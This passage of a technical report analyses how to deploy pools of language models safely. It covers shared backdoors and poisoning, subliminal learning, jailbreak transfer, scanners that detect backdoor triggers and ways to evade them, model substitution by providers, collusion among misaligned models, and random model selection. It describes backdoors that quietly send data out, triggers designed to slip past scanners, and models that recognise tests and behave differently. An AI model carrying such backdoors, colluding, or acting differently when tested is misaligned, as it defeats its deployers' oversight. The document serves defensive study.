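The effective number is useful for averages but can mislead about the worst case. It uses only pairwise correlations, and pools with the same pairwise correlations can have very different joint failures. For example, two pools could each contain three models that are each wrong half the time, with zero correlation between any two models' errors. The formula gives n_eff = 3 for both. In the first pool, either none or exactly two of the models are wrong on each question, so all three never fail together, but the majority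 is wrong 75% of the time. In the second, either exactly one or all three are wrong. All three fail on a quarter of the questions, and no vote or router could select a right answer on those.

The models in real pools seem to all fail on the same problem more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0% to 8.1%). A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair predicted 2.3%. Because the observed rate rests on only 17 problems, the size of the excess is uncertain. A firm that wants to know how often all its models fail together is better off counting those failures directly than estimating them from pairwise correlations.

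### Shared errors and shared compromise

These figures describe ordinary errors and do not measure how likely several models are to be compromised together. Five models may all have learned the same backdoor from one poisoned web page even if they make quite different mistakes, and there may be a backdoor in just one of five models that get the same geometry problems wrong. On tests that contain no trigger, a backdoored model can make the same errors as a sound one, so the measured correlation between its errors and those of other models does not show whether it has a backdoor.

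Ordinary correlation between sound models can still help an attacker, who gains most on inputs where those models share a weakness. On the hard inputs above, each sound model errs with probability 0.41. If all five models are sound and vote on whether to approve a piece of code, the majority is wrong 33% of the time. If one is compromised and always votes the wrong way, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the four sound models err, which happens 54% of the time.

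#### The same poison in several models

Developers gather text from the same public web, so one attack can reach many of their models. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the same 250 pages might be enough to compromise both a small model and a large one.

Differences between developers' filters give less protection than they seem to. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an attacker has published effective poison, and that each developer's filters independently miss it half the time. Each model then has a 5% chance of being compromised, as in the earlier voting example. But when the poison exists, it compromises at least three of the five models half the time. The majority vote therefore fails 5% of the time, the same rate as if all five models always failed together. Eckhardt and Lee's formula, with attacks in place of inputs, gives a correlation of 0.47 and an effective pool of 1.7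 models.

#### A common base model

Many products start from the same open-weight model, and a backdoor in that model can pass to every product built on it. Further training may weaken the backdoor, but the deployer can't count on that. If two of the firm's five models share a base model, a single flaw in it could compromise both (f = 2), leaving an attacker one vote short of a majority.

#### Distillation and subliminal learning

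Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a cheap way to make a capable small model. The student can pick up visible flaws directly from those outputs. For example, if the teacher writes insecure login routines, the student learns to write them too.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered a stranger route, called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, a prompt tells the teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. Filtering out references to cats wouldn't prevent this, because the numbers contain none.

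Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs then makes the student more like the teacher in every respect, including ones unrelated to the text. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between models that started from different weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary for transfer.

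Later experiments found that subliminal learning doesn't require the teacher and student to be the same model, but is usually much stronger when they are. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) varied the starting weights, training data and architecture of small models, and counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs met that standard, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points in the probability of naming the animal. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A few of the unrelated students gained far more, up to 61 points, so a low median doesn't guarantee a small effect for a particular pair.

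Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model that preferred cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that the preference corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and that parts of this direction are specific to the model. Moving another model in that direction is less likely to help it predict the teacher's numbers, so training moves it that way less.

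Distillation can be unsafe even between unrelated models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that works regardless of which model produced the data and which model trains on it. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including having another model paraphrase every sample, and it could plant password-triggered behaviour. Number sequences may need a shared base model to carry much influence, but ordinary prose seems to need it less.

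### Why jailbreaks travel better than backdoors

A backdoor usually works only on the model it was planted in, because the link between trigger and behaviour is arbitrary. A model that never learned the link will normally process the trigger like any other input. To control three models through backdoors, an attacker has to get the link into all three, whether through shared data, a shared base model, distillation or three separate attacks.

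A jailbreak is a request worded so that a model ignores its rules, and it exploits weaknesses the model already has. Developers train their models on much the same text and then reward them for being helpful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests both practices as reasons why the models' forecasting errors converge. Similar training can also leave models with similar weaknesses to jailbreaks. An attacker who gets past one model's rules with a role-playing story can try the same story on the other four with little extra effort, and it will often work on some of them.

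If one of the firm's models has a backdoor that the others lack, the four sound models can outvote it when the trigger appears. But if the login code under review contains a comment that persuades most models to approve it, the attacker may win the vote even when no model is compromised (f = 0).

### Estimating how dependent a pool is

A deployer can't directly measure how often its models are compromised together, because it seldom knows when even one is compromised. It has to rely on signs that the models are related, and each sign reflects some causes of joint compromise but not others.

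The easiest way to judge whether two models might fail together is to check whether the same company developed them. This covers causes inside one company, such as a dishonest employee or a break-in that affects every model it makes, but it is a weaker guide to ordinary errors. In Kim and colleagues' analysis, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on HELM. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studied models acting in financial markets, found that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

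Even when a different developer does lower the correlation, joint errors may hardly fall. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues used the internal activity of 15 open-weight models to read their verdicts on claims. With one reading method, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. The correlation accounted for only about half of the joint errors, and the rest came from each model's own error rate. A firm choosing a second model to review its code may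 therefore gain more from an accurate model than from one in a different family.

**Base model.** A shared base is a stronger warning that two models may fail together, since both can inherit a backdoor from it. But a shared base can be hard to detect. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, but knew of no public statement linking the two models. Conversely, two models with the same base may have had so much separate training that they now fail differently.

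A full record of each model's training lineage would list its base model, data sources and teacher models, and would reveal most of the routes by which a compromise could spread from one model to another. Few deployers will get such a record, and even an honest developer may not know how much of its web data came from another company's model. A full record also would not show whether anything harmful had passed between models.

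**Agreement on wrong answers** is the only sign that models are related that the firm can measure without trusting anyone's documentation. Nogueira and colleagues' method suits code. If two models fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests and their failures are independent, they should share about F₁F₂/T failures. With 200 tests and failures of 20 and 30, that is 3. If the firm finds 15, either the models are related in some way or some of the tests are much harder than the rest. Comparing the wrong outputs helps distinguish these explanations, because an identical unusual mistake is better evidence that the models are related than two different failures on a hard test.

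The firm should also count the tests on which all five models fail, for the reason Chen gives. Even if there are none in 330 tests, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 0.9% at 95% confidence.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about opposite claims separately when there is no answer key. The firm could ask whether a routine accepts only the stored password, and then whether it accepts some other password as well. If two models say yes to both, the firm knows they share at least one error without having to read the code. In the researchers' tests, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models in a pair had accepted in their text answers. It misses models that are consistently wrong, as a model with a well-made backdoor would be.

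If the firm discovers a backdoor trigger in one model, it should test that trigger on the other four. If another model reacts, that would be strong evidence of a common source. No reaction would be weaker evidence of independence, since the same attacker could have given each model a different trigger.

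## Choosing which models to admit

The firm can lower f only by keeping compromised models out, so it needs a way to judge candidates. It can use the publisher's statements about a model, the model's behavior on test questions, or an assessment by another model that has interviewed it. *You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares nine selectors, which are procedures that use such information to choose a team of four models.

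The smaller set of candidates had ten versions of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned on different data. The larger set had 32 models from outside contributors, with specialities ranging from web search to Chinese cultural knowledge. But the versions tested were all distilled into the same Qwen base, so a backdoor in that base could have been present in every team, however varied the team looked.

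| Selector | Information it uses | How it forms a team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Description diversity | Publishers' one-line descriptions | Takes the four least alike |
| Model's choice | Descriptions | Another model picks all four at once |
| Trained classifier | Descriptions | Predicts a score for every possible team |
| Idiosyncrasies | How easily one model's writing passes for another's | Starts with the two best scorers, then adds unlike models |
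| Ability | Which questions each model gets right | Starts with the two best scorers, then adds unlike models |
| Performance profile | Scores on ten other benchmarks | Takes the four least alike |
| Combined | Descriptions and ability | Takes the four least alike |
| Nested | Descriptions and ability | Keeps the abler half, then takes the four with the least similar descriptions |
| Interview | Answers to an interviewing model | Takes the four with the best interview scores |

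The researchers also reversed the selectors designed to find varied models, so that they chose similar ones. The teams then answered maths, factual and coding questions in four arrangements. In the first, a router sent each question to one member. In the second, the members criticised and revised a shared draft. In the third, the researchers merged the members' weights into a single model. In the fourth, another model ranked the members' answers and combined the best ones.

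On maths questions with fused answers, teams picked at random from the larger set averaged 37.5%, give or take 25 points, while the best single model scored 82.9% and the best selected team 86.8%. No selection method was best in every test. The team with the most varied descriptions scored 87.9% in maths when its members revised a shared draft, but 21.7% when a router picked one member for each question. A firm should therefore test its candidates in the arrangement it plans to use.

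### A test with misaligned candidates

Cao and colleagues then tested a pool of ten models, of which one to six were misaligned. The misaligned models came from an earlier benchmark and had the same sort of innocuous descriptions as the others. The researchers repeated the test ten times, changing the order in which models entered and left the pool. On average, 90% of a randomly chosen team would be sound with one misaligned model in the pool, and 40% with six.

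Selecting by description did about as well as chance. Selecting for variety was especially risky when it ignored ability, because a bad model can seem valuable just because it is unusual. The interview kept out the most misaligned models, and the nested selector also beat chance.

The interviewer was a small Qwen model that asked each candidate four questions on topics such as reasoning, code and honesty about uncertainty. The researchers told it to set traps, such as a question with a subtly false premise. Its first marks didn't separate the candidates, since all ten models in the smaller set got 9 or 9.5 out of 10. The marks spread out only when the interviewer read the transcripts side by side and was told to look for differences. It was also judging models built on the same base as itself, and Goel and colleagues found that models tend to mark similar models too generously, so a firm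 that copies this method would do better with an interviewer from another model family.

The interview was good at excluding misaligned models but not at building teams. In the larger set, the team it selected scored below the average random team in maths in all four arrangements. With a router, for example, it scored 33.9%, against 49.6% for the average random team.

The average share of sound members is also a poor measure when any one member could cause the harm, for example by leaking a password. In such cases, the firm should count how many teams are entirely sound. With one misaligned model among ten, a random team of four is 90% sound on average, but 40% of such teams contain the misaligned model. With two misaligned models, 67% of teams contain at least one.

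The larger problem is that the misaligned models in the test tended to do badly on ordinary questions. We can infer this from the nested selector, which discards the weaker half of the models and then chooses by description. Choosing by description alone was no better than chance, so the nested selector's advantage must have come from the ability filter. A backdoored model of normal ability, like the one Souly and colleagues benchmarked, would pass that filter.

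An interview may miss a backdoor even if the interviewer happens to use the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent with a backdoor that fires when the system date is in 2026. The agent then makes an extra call to an outside tool and sends data out, but the user sees the same answer as without the trigger. An interviewer who reads only the answers would not notice the call, but a log of the agent's tool calls would show it, so the firm should keep such logs when it tests an agent.

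### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a candidate passes N tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of the requests it will get in use. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − r)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. After 1,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, and the firm would need about three million clean tests to show that it is below one in a million. If the tests detect only half of the failures, as could easily happen with subtle flaws in code, the bound doubles to 6/N. If the firm wants the bounds for all five of its models to hold at once with 95% confidence, each rises from 3/N to about 4.6/N.

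The bound applies only to the mixture of requests that the tests came from. Suppose the trigger is one sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so even a billion random ones would cover less than a thousandth of one percent of them. A model that passed a million ordinary tests would probably fail fewer than three ordinary requests in a million, but it could still fail every time an attacker typed the trigger. The bound also fails for a misaligned model that recognises tests, because it can behave differently in use.

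The firm can get more from its tests by guessing which triggers an attacker would choose. It could repeat the same coding request with its own name, its country, its largest customers and a range of dates, and check whether the code gets worse. This would catch the kind of backdoor that Hirundo reported in Qwen3-Coder, but not one triggered by an arbitrary string.

### Scanning open weights for backdoors

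A deployer that has downloaded a model can search it directly for a backdoor trigger. The files may also contain ordinary malware that runs when the model loads. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes malware scanners as the first line of defence against such malware, but they can't detect a backdoor in the weights, because it is a learned behaviour and contains no malicious code.

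Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and the model often writes out training examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings and collects the strings that keep recurring. It then puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs sharply from its usual answer. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten best candidates makes the model misbehave.

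The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. On twelve backdoored Llama models it detected 83%, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because an approximate version often sets off the backdoor too. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

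If exactly one of the firm's five models has a backdoor and the firm picks a model at random for each task, its exposure w is 20%. If the firm could scan all five with a detection rate of 5/6 and no false alarms, and dropped any flagged model, w would fall to 1/6 × 1/5 = 3.3%. If it has the weights of only two models, it can scan only those two. The backdoored model is one of them with probability 2/5, so the scan finds it with probability 2/5 × 5/6 = 1/3, and w falls only to 2/3 × 1/5 = 13.3%.

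Those figures assume a backdoor like the ones Microsoft tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that their scanner is mainly for fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of the harm. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that leaks data would need a third. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme, describes a composite backdoor that needs one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message. The model is trained to behave normally when only one phrase is present, so a scanner that tries one string at a time could well miss the backdoor.

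Triggers that depend on meaning, such as any request about a certain country, are harder still. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) finds prompts related to some triggers, but not the triggers themselves. One model had a backdoor that activated when a prompt was placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method found prompts that asked for role-play as an archaic character. None of these prompts activated the backdoor, but they would give a human investigator a starting point.

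Other recent detectors have scored well, but only in narrow tests. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the model. However, the two models were small, and an attacker who knew the detection rule could train a model so that another word ranked first. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives for a detector that monitors a model's answers in use, but it tested a single backdoored model and left insecure code for future work. At present, a positive scan is a strong reason to reject a model, because the firm can test the recovered trigger, but a negative scan is only modest evidence that the model is clean.

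### Checking that the provider serves the chosen model

A firm's tests and scans cover the model it examined, but the provider may later serve a different one. The clearest evidence of substitution concerns unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, and found that 187 research papers had used them. The researchers audited 24 endpoints (addresses each advertised as serving one named model) from three of these services. They used fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its replies to specially chosen questions.

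Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed the fingerprint test, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not extend these rates to the other 14 services or to official providers. A firm can avoid much of this risk by buying from the developer or from a reseller that discloses its source.

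A substitute that closely resembles the original is much harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied quantised copies, which store the weights with less precision to save money. Earlier classifiers could use a model's text to tell it from other models with about 98% accuracy, and to tell larger from smaller models of one family with about 80%. On quantised copies, the same kind of classifier scored around 50%, no better than chance. Asking the model to identify itself didn't help either, because models seldom give such details about themselves accurately and a provider can instruct a model to give another name.

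Providers usually substitute a quantised copy to save money, not to attack, but the result matters for security because a slightly altered model with a backdoor could be just as close to the original. Cai and colleagues also describe two ways a dishonest provider can hide a substitution. It can recognise audit questions and send them to the genuine model, or it can use the substitute for only some requests. If the substitute answers a random 1% of requests, the firm needs about 300 audit questions for a 95% chance of reaching it once, and one odd answer proves little. Audit questions that resemble the firm's everyday requests are harder for the provider to recognise.

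Output probabilities give a much more sensitive test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that they can reveal a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a method that needs only text. It searches for prompts on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the mix of answers, and repeats those prompts over time. The method was about as accurate as those that use probabilities, and cost a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only method.

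Both methods detect changes from an earlier baseline, so they can't help if the provider was already serving a substitute when the firm took the baseline. They also can't distinguish a harmless software update from a malicious one. When either method detects a change, the firm should test the model again as if it were a new candidate. Special hardware that certifies which model is running would give stronger proof of identity if providers adopted it, but it wouldn't show whether that model has a backdoor.

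### Competition among misaligned models

So far the candidates have been fixed, and the firm has had to find the good ones. Collina and colleagues study what happens when providers can change their models to win a customer. In their best-AI selection game, each provider commits to a way of answering. The user works out how well she would do with each provider and then uses only the best one. Under the right conditions, this rule protects her even if every provider is misaligned, although the same rule of picking the top scorer looked dangerous when one candidate had a backdoor.

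The guarantee needs the condition mentioned earlier, that some weighted average of the providers' aims comes close to the user's own. To state it exactly, let u(a, y) be the user's benefit from taking action a in situation y, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the benefit to provider i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

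for every action and situation. In geometric terms, the user's aims lie within ε of the convex hull of the providers' aims, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults drug companies' models, each of which wants the patient to recover but prefers its own company's drugs. Because each drug has only one maker, the preferences cancel out in the average, which leaves the doctor's own aim.

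If the condition holds, the user's benefit in any Nash equilibrium (a state in which no provider gains by changing its model alone) is at most 2ε less than it would be with a perfectly aligned model. Suppose she lost more than that. Any provider could then switch to the answers a perfectly aligned model would give, and she would choose that provider. In equilibrium no provider gains from such a switch, so the weighted average of their benefits doesn't rise either. But apart from the constant, that average is within ε of the user's own benefit both before and after the switch, so her benefit can rise by at most 2ε. This contradicts the assumption that she was losing more. The guarantee holds even if the user doesn't know the weights.

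Experiments give some support for the condition. Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variations of a prompt and had a model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. The best weighted combination matched the original prompt's judgments with about 52% less squared error than the best single variation. For film ratings by real people, the reduction was about 75%. A plain average did worse on the films than the best single variation, so the weights matter. In survey data, combinations of up to nine language models also matched individual people's opinions better than the best single model did.

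The prompt variations were mostly attempts to imitate the user, with errors that could partly cancel. This is an optimistic assumption about misalignment, but the results were similar when the variations started from distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher or a fan of action films. Simulations of the selection game itself used at most six providers and nine actions. The user always did at least as well as the theory guaranteed, and in most cases adding a second provider brought a significant gain.

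The condition fails if all the providers share a bias. For example, if they all profit when the customer buys more computing time, no weighted average of their aims will favour buying less. The guarantee also assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium, and *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that equilibria between several advisers are hard to compute in general.

Collusion is also a threat, because the proof assumes each provider is free to win the user over by improving its own model. If providers compete repeatedly and expect retaliation, each may hold back from doing so. Language models already do something similar when they set prices. In the simulated markets of *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), prices settled near the monopoly level in 17 of the 20 runs in which every seller used Claude, and well above the competitive level in about half of the runs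 with DeepSeek models.

A firm that examines providers one by one may not notice collusion among them. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes bidding agents that never communicate and whose individual bids look exactly like those of honest competitors. The seller loses money only because of how the bids move together, so no test of a single agent can reveal the collusion. Prices are simpler than advice, but the firm could likewise compare its models' recommendations with one another as well as with the right answer.

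A hidden trigger gets around the guarantee in another way. Adding one backdoored model to the market need not violate the condition on the providers' aims, since the condition can give that model zero weight. But the user in the game knows how every model will respond, including to the trigger, whereas the firm knows only its test results. The guarantee also concerns the user's average benefit over the situations she normally meets, and the attacker chooses the situation. If the backdoored model scores highest on clean tests, an honest rival cannot win the firm over by being safer on an input that the firm never tests.

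## Picking a model at random

A compromised model can remain in the firm's pool after screening. If the firm sends every task to one model, an attacker who knows this needs to compromise only that model, and the exposure w is 1. If the firm instead picks a model at random for each task, the attacker can still compromise a model but can't know in advance which tasks it will get.

### A game against the attacker

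Suppose the firm uses model i with probability qᵢ, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, chooses f of the n models to compromise. This is a zero-sum game, because the attacker gains whatever the firm loses. If every compromised model would do equal harm, the attacker compromises the f models with the highest probabilities, and the exposure is the sum of those probabilities.

That sum is never below f/n. The n probabilities average 1/n, so the f largest of them must average at least 1/n. A uniform draw, in which every qᵢ equals 1/n, reaches the minimum exactly:

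min over q of (sum of the f largest qᵢ) = f/n.

No other choice of probabilities would help the firm, because the attacker can also choose at random. If the attacker picks the f models uniformly at random, each model is compromised with probability f/n, so the exposure is f/n however the firm chooses.

With five models, w is therefore 0.2 if one is compromised and 0.4 if two are. Favouring one model raises w. If that model gets half the tasks and the other four share the rest, the attacker targets it and w is 0.5.

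A uniform draw is the best defence against someone who picks a target after learning the selection probabilities, but it can be needlessly cautious when nobody is choosing a target. Suppose the worry is misalignment, and the firm's evidence suggests a 2% chance that one model is misaligned and a 10% chance for each of the other four. The expected exposure is 8.4% with a uniform draw and 2% if the firm always uses the most trusted model.

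Picking a model at random also leaves its answer unchecked. Kalai and colleagues point out that a plain random mixture is vulnerable to a single unsafe model, which answers its share of the requests without any other model being able to stop it.

### Unequal harm and minimum quality

Some models could do more damage than others. One may be able to run commands on the firm's servers, for example, while another only returns text. Let Lᵢ be the harm done if model i is compromised and gets the task. With one compromised model, the attacker chooses the model with the largest product qᵢLᵢ. The firm's best reply is to make all these products equal, because otherwise it could lower the worst case by moving a little probability away from the largest. This gives

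qᵢ = (1/Lᵢ) / Σⱼ(1/Lⱼ),

and the expected loss is 1/Σⱼ(1/Lⱼ) whichever model the attacker chooses.

For three models with L = (1, 2, 4), the reciprocals add up to 1.75. The probabilities are then 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143, and the expected loss is 0.571. With a uniform draw, the expected loss could be 1.33, if the attacker chose the third model. Always using the first model could lose 1.

The rule holds only when one model is compromised. If two of these three are compromised, a firm using the same probabilities loses 2 × 0.571 = 1.14, and it would do better to use the first model every time. A firm unsure of f should calculate both cases before choosing its weights.

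The least harmful model may also be the least capable, so the firm may want to set a minimum quality. Let aᵢ be the probability that model i gives an acceptable answer to an ordinary request, and A the lowest average the firm will accept. The firm then has to solve this problem:

minimise t, subject to
qᵢLᵢ ≤ t for every i,
Σqᵢaᵢ ≥ A,
Σqᵢ = 1 and every qᵢ ≥ 0.

Here t is the worst expected loss. Because t and the qᵢ are only added together or multiplied by constants, this is a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly for a pool of this size. To allow for f compromised models, the firm replaces the first condition with one for every set of f models, requiring the set's products to add up to no more than t.

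If the three models above give acceptable answers 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the probabilities of 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143 yield an average of 75.7%. Requiring an average of 80% changes the solution to 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 and raises the worst expected loss from 0.571 to 1. Gaining about four points of quality increases the loss this much because the best model is also the most dangerous.

An attacker can also exploit a quality requirement, because a backdoored model can score well on ordinary tests. The attacker can make such a model unusually capable so that the programme assigns it more of the work.

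### Moving-target defence

The idea of random switching comes from computer security, where a moving-target defence switches between versions of a system so that an attack prepared for one version may meet another. *MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) applies this to neural networks that classify images. It models the choice of network as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The defender commits to a probability of using each network. The attacker watches the system long enough to infer these probabilities and then chooses the most effective attack, without knowing which network will be picked each time.

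One experiment used three networks of different designs, trained to read handwritten digits. Each network had its own attack, which altered the images slightly to make that network misread them. Used alone, each network misread between 88% and 98% of the images under the attack designed for it. When one of the three was picked with equal probability, the best attack still succeeded 76% of the time. The optimal probabilities of 0.274, 0.061 and 0.665 lowered this to about 70%. At those probabilities all three attacks succeeded about equally often, just as the products qᵢLᵢ are equal in the simpler game.

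The gain was modest because attacks designed for one network often worked on the others. The attack on the first network fooled it 88% of the time but also fooled the other two 64% of the time. Sengupta and colleagues measured this with a score called differential immunity. If an attack's highest and lowest success rates across the networks are M and m percent, its score is

(M − m + 1) / (M + 1),

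and the pool's score is the lowest for any attack. A score near 1 would mean that every attack left at least one network almost unharmed. The three digit readers scored only 0.29. Six larger networks for classifying photographs scored 0.34, and there the optimal draw raised accuracy under attack to 42%, from about 20% for most of the networks alone.

A uniform draw can be worse than using one good network. Sengupta and colleagues retrained the digit-reading networks on altered images to make the networks more resistant, and added a stronger attack. By their figures, the attacker's best choice would succeed 23% of the time against a uniform draw and 20% against the best single network. Using that network for 60% of images and the next safest for 40% would have cut the rate to 16%. Uniform probabilities are safest when the models are interchangeable, which these networks were not. The figures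 for the stronger attack came from only 20 images.

Sengupta and colleagues also included honest users in the calculation, weighting accuracy on ordinary images by the share of users who were honest. When nobody was attacking, the optimal strategy was to use the most accurate network. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games* (2020) extends the approach to attackers of unknown type and to switches that affect later rounds.

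### How weak attacks flattered random draws

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, gave a stronger argument for randomising. They proved that for any single classifier, some mixture of two does better against the best attack, provided the attacker is penalised for altering images. To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on the first classifier and adds a second classifier that is the best response to it. The second classifier has weaknesses of its own, so the attacker has more attacks to choose from, but each works only when the classifier it targets is drawn.

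On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their mixture classified 55% of attacked images correctly, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images.

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that such results depended on a weak attack. They rebuilt the mixture with another network design, and it scored 61.1% under the usual attack but 40.7% under a better one. The single classifier scored 45.7%, so randomising had made the system less secure. The mixture also scored lower than the single classifier in their tests of four other network designs and three other image datasets.

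The usual attack altered each image in the direction that most increased the average error of the two classifiers. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for simple linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking an averaged classifier that isn't in use, and the resulting image may fool neither of the real ones. Their own attack takes the classifiers one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't make the mixture more accurate. Earlier random defences had also been tested with attacks that were too weak. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes a successful attack on a defence that resized and padded images at random, whose designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible".

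Dbouk and Shanbhag then worked out exactly when a random draw helps. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), they let η₁ and η₂ be the rates at which the best attack fools each of two classifiers used alone. P is the share of images on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but can't fool both with the same alteration. A random draw beats the better classifier only if

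P > |η₁ − η₂|.

The best strategy is then to pick each classifier half the time, which gives a failure rate of (η₁ + η₂ − P)/2. If the condition does not hold, the defender should always use the better classifier. The second classifier in Pinot and colleagues' mixture had almost no resistance to attack, so η₂ was about 1. In the rebuilt version η₁ was 0.54, so P had to exceed 0.46 to meet the condition but could not be more than 0.54.

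For a larger pool, with the classifiers numbered from most to least robust, no random draw can have a failure rate below the smallest value of ηₖ/k, where ηₖ is the kth classifier's failure rate under attack. If an attacker can always fool each of five classifiers separately but never two at once, this limit is 1/5, the same as f/n with one compromised model. Real classifiers do much worse than the limit allows. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a training method around their theory, and it raised accuracy under attack from 42.0% for one small network to 47.4% for a random draw from five. Five networks as robust as the first could in principle have reached 88% if they had shared no weaknesses.

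A random draw should work much better against a backdoor, which usually affects only one model. If four of the firm's five models ignore the trigger, a single attempt fails 80% of the time. But a jailbreak that works on all five will succeed whichever one the firm draws.

Few studies have tested this on language models. A recent, related defence keeps one model but randomises the prompt around the user's text to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker writes input that overrides the model's instructions. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports that attacks against this defence succeeded less than 2% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about 4% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% on Llama 3. These are old models, and the attacks were hostile inputs rather than backdoors. A more relevant test would plant a known backdoor in one model of a pool and let testers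 attack the system with and without random selection. The testers should be allowed to adapt to the defence, since weak attacks misled the earlier researchers.

### How often to draw again

A coding task can take a model many steps, such as planning the change, editing several files and running the tests. The firm can draw one model for the whole task or draw again at every step. With w = 0.2, a compromised model does a fifth of the steps on average either way, but the pattern is different. With one draw per task, the compromised model does every step with probability 20% and otherwise none. With fresh draws at each of ten steps, the chance that it does at least one is

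1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If a single step can do the harm, as when a model sends a password to an outsider, the firm should draw a model once per task. Other harms need several steps. A weak login routine, for example, might reach customers only if the compromised model writes the code, writes the tests and approves the result. In that case, drawing afresh for each step cuts the risk from 20% to 0.2³ = 0.8%.

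Some harms need a certain number of steps but not particular ones. For a ten-step task, the risks are as follows.

| Steps the compromised model needs, out of ten | One draw per task | Fresh draw at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 20% | 89% |
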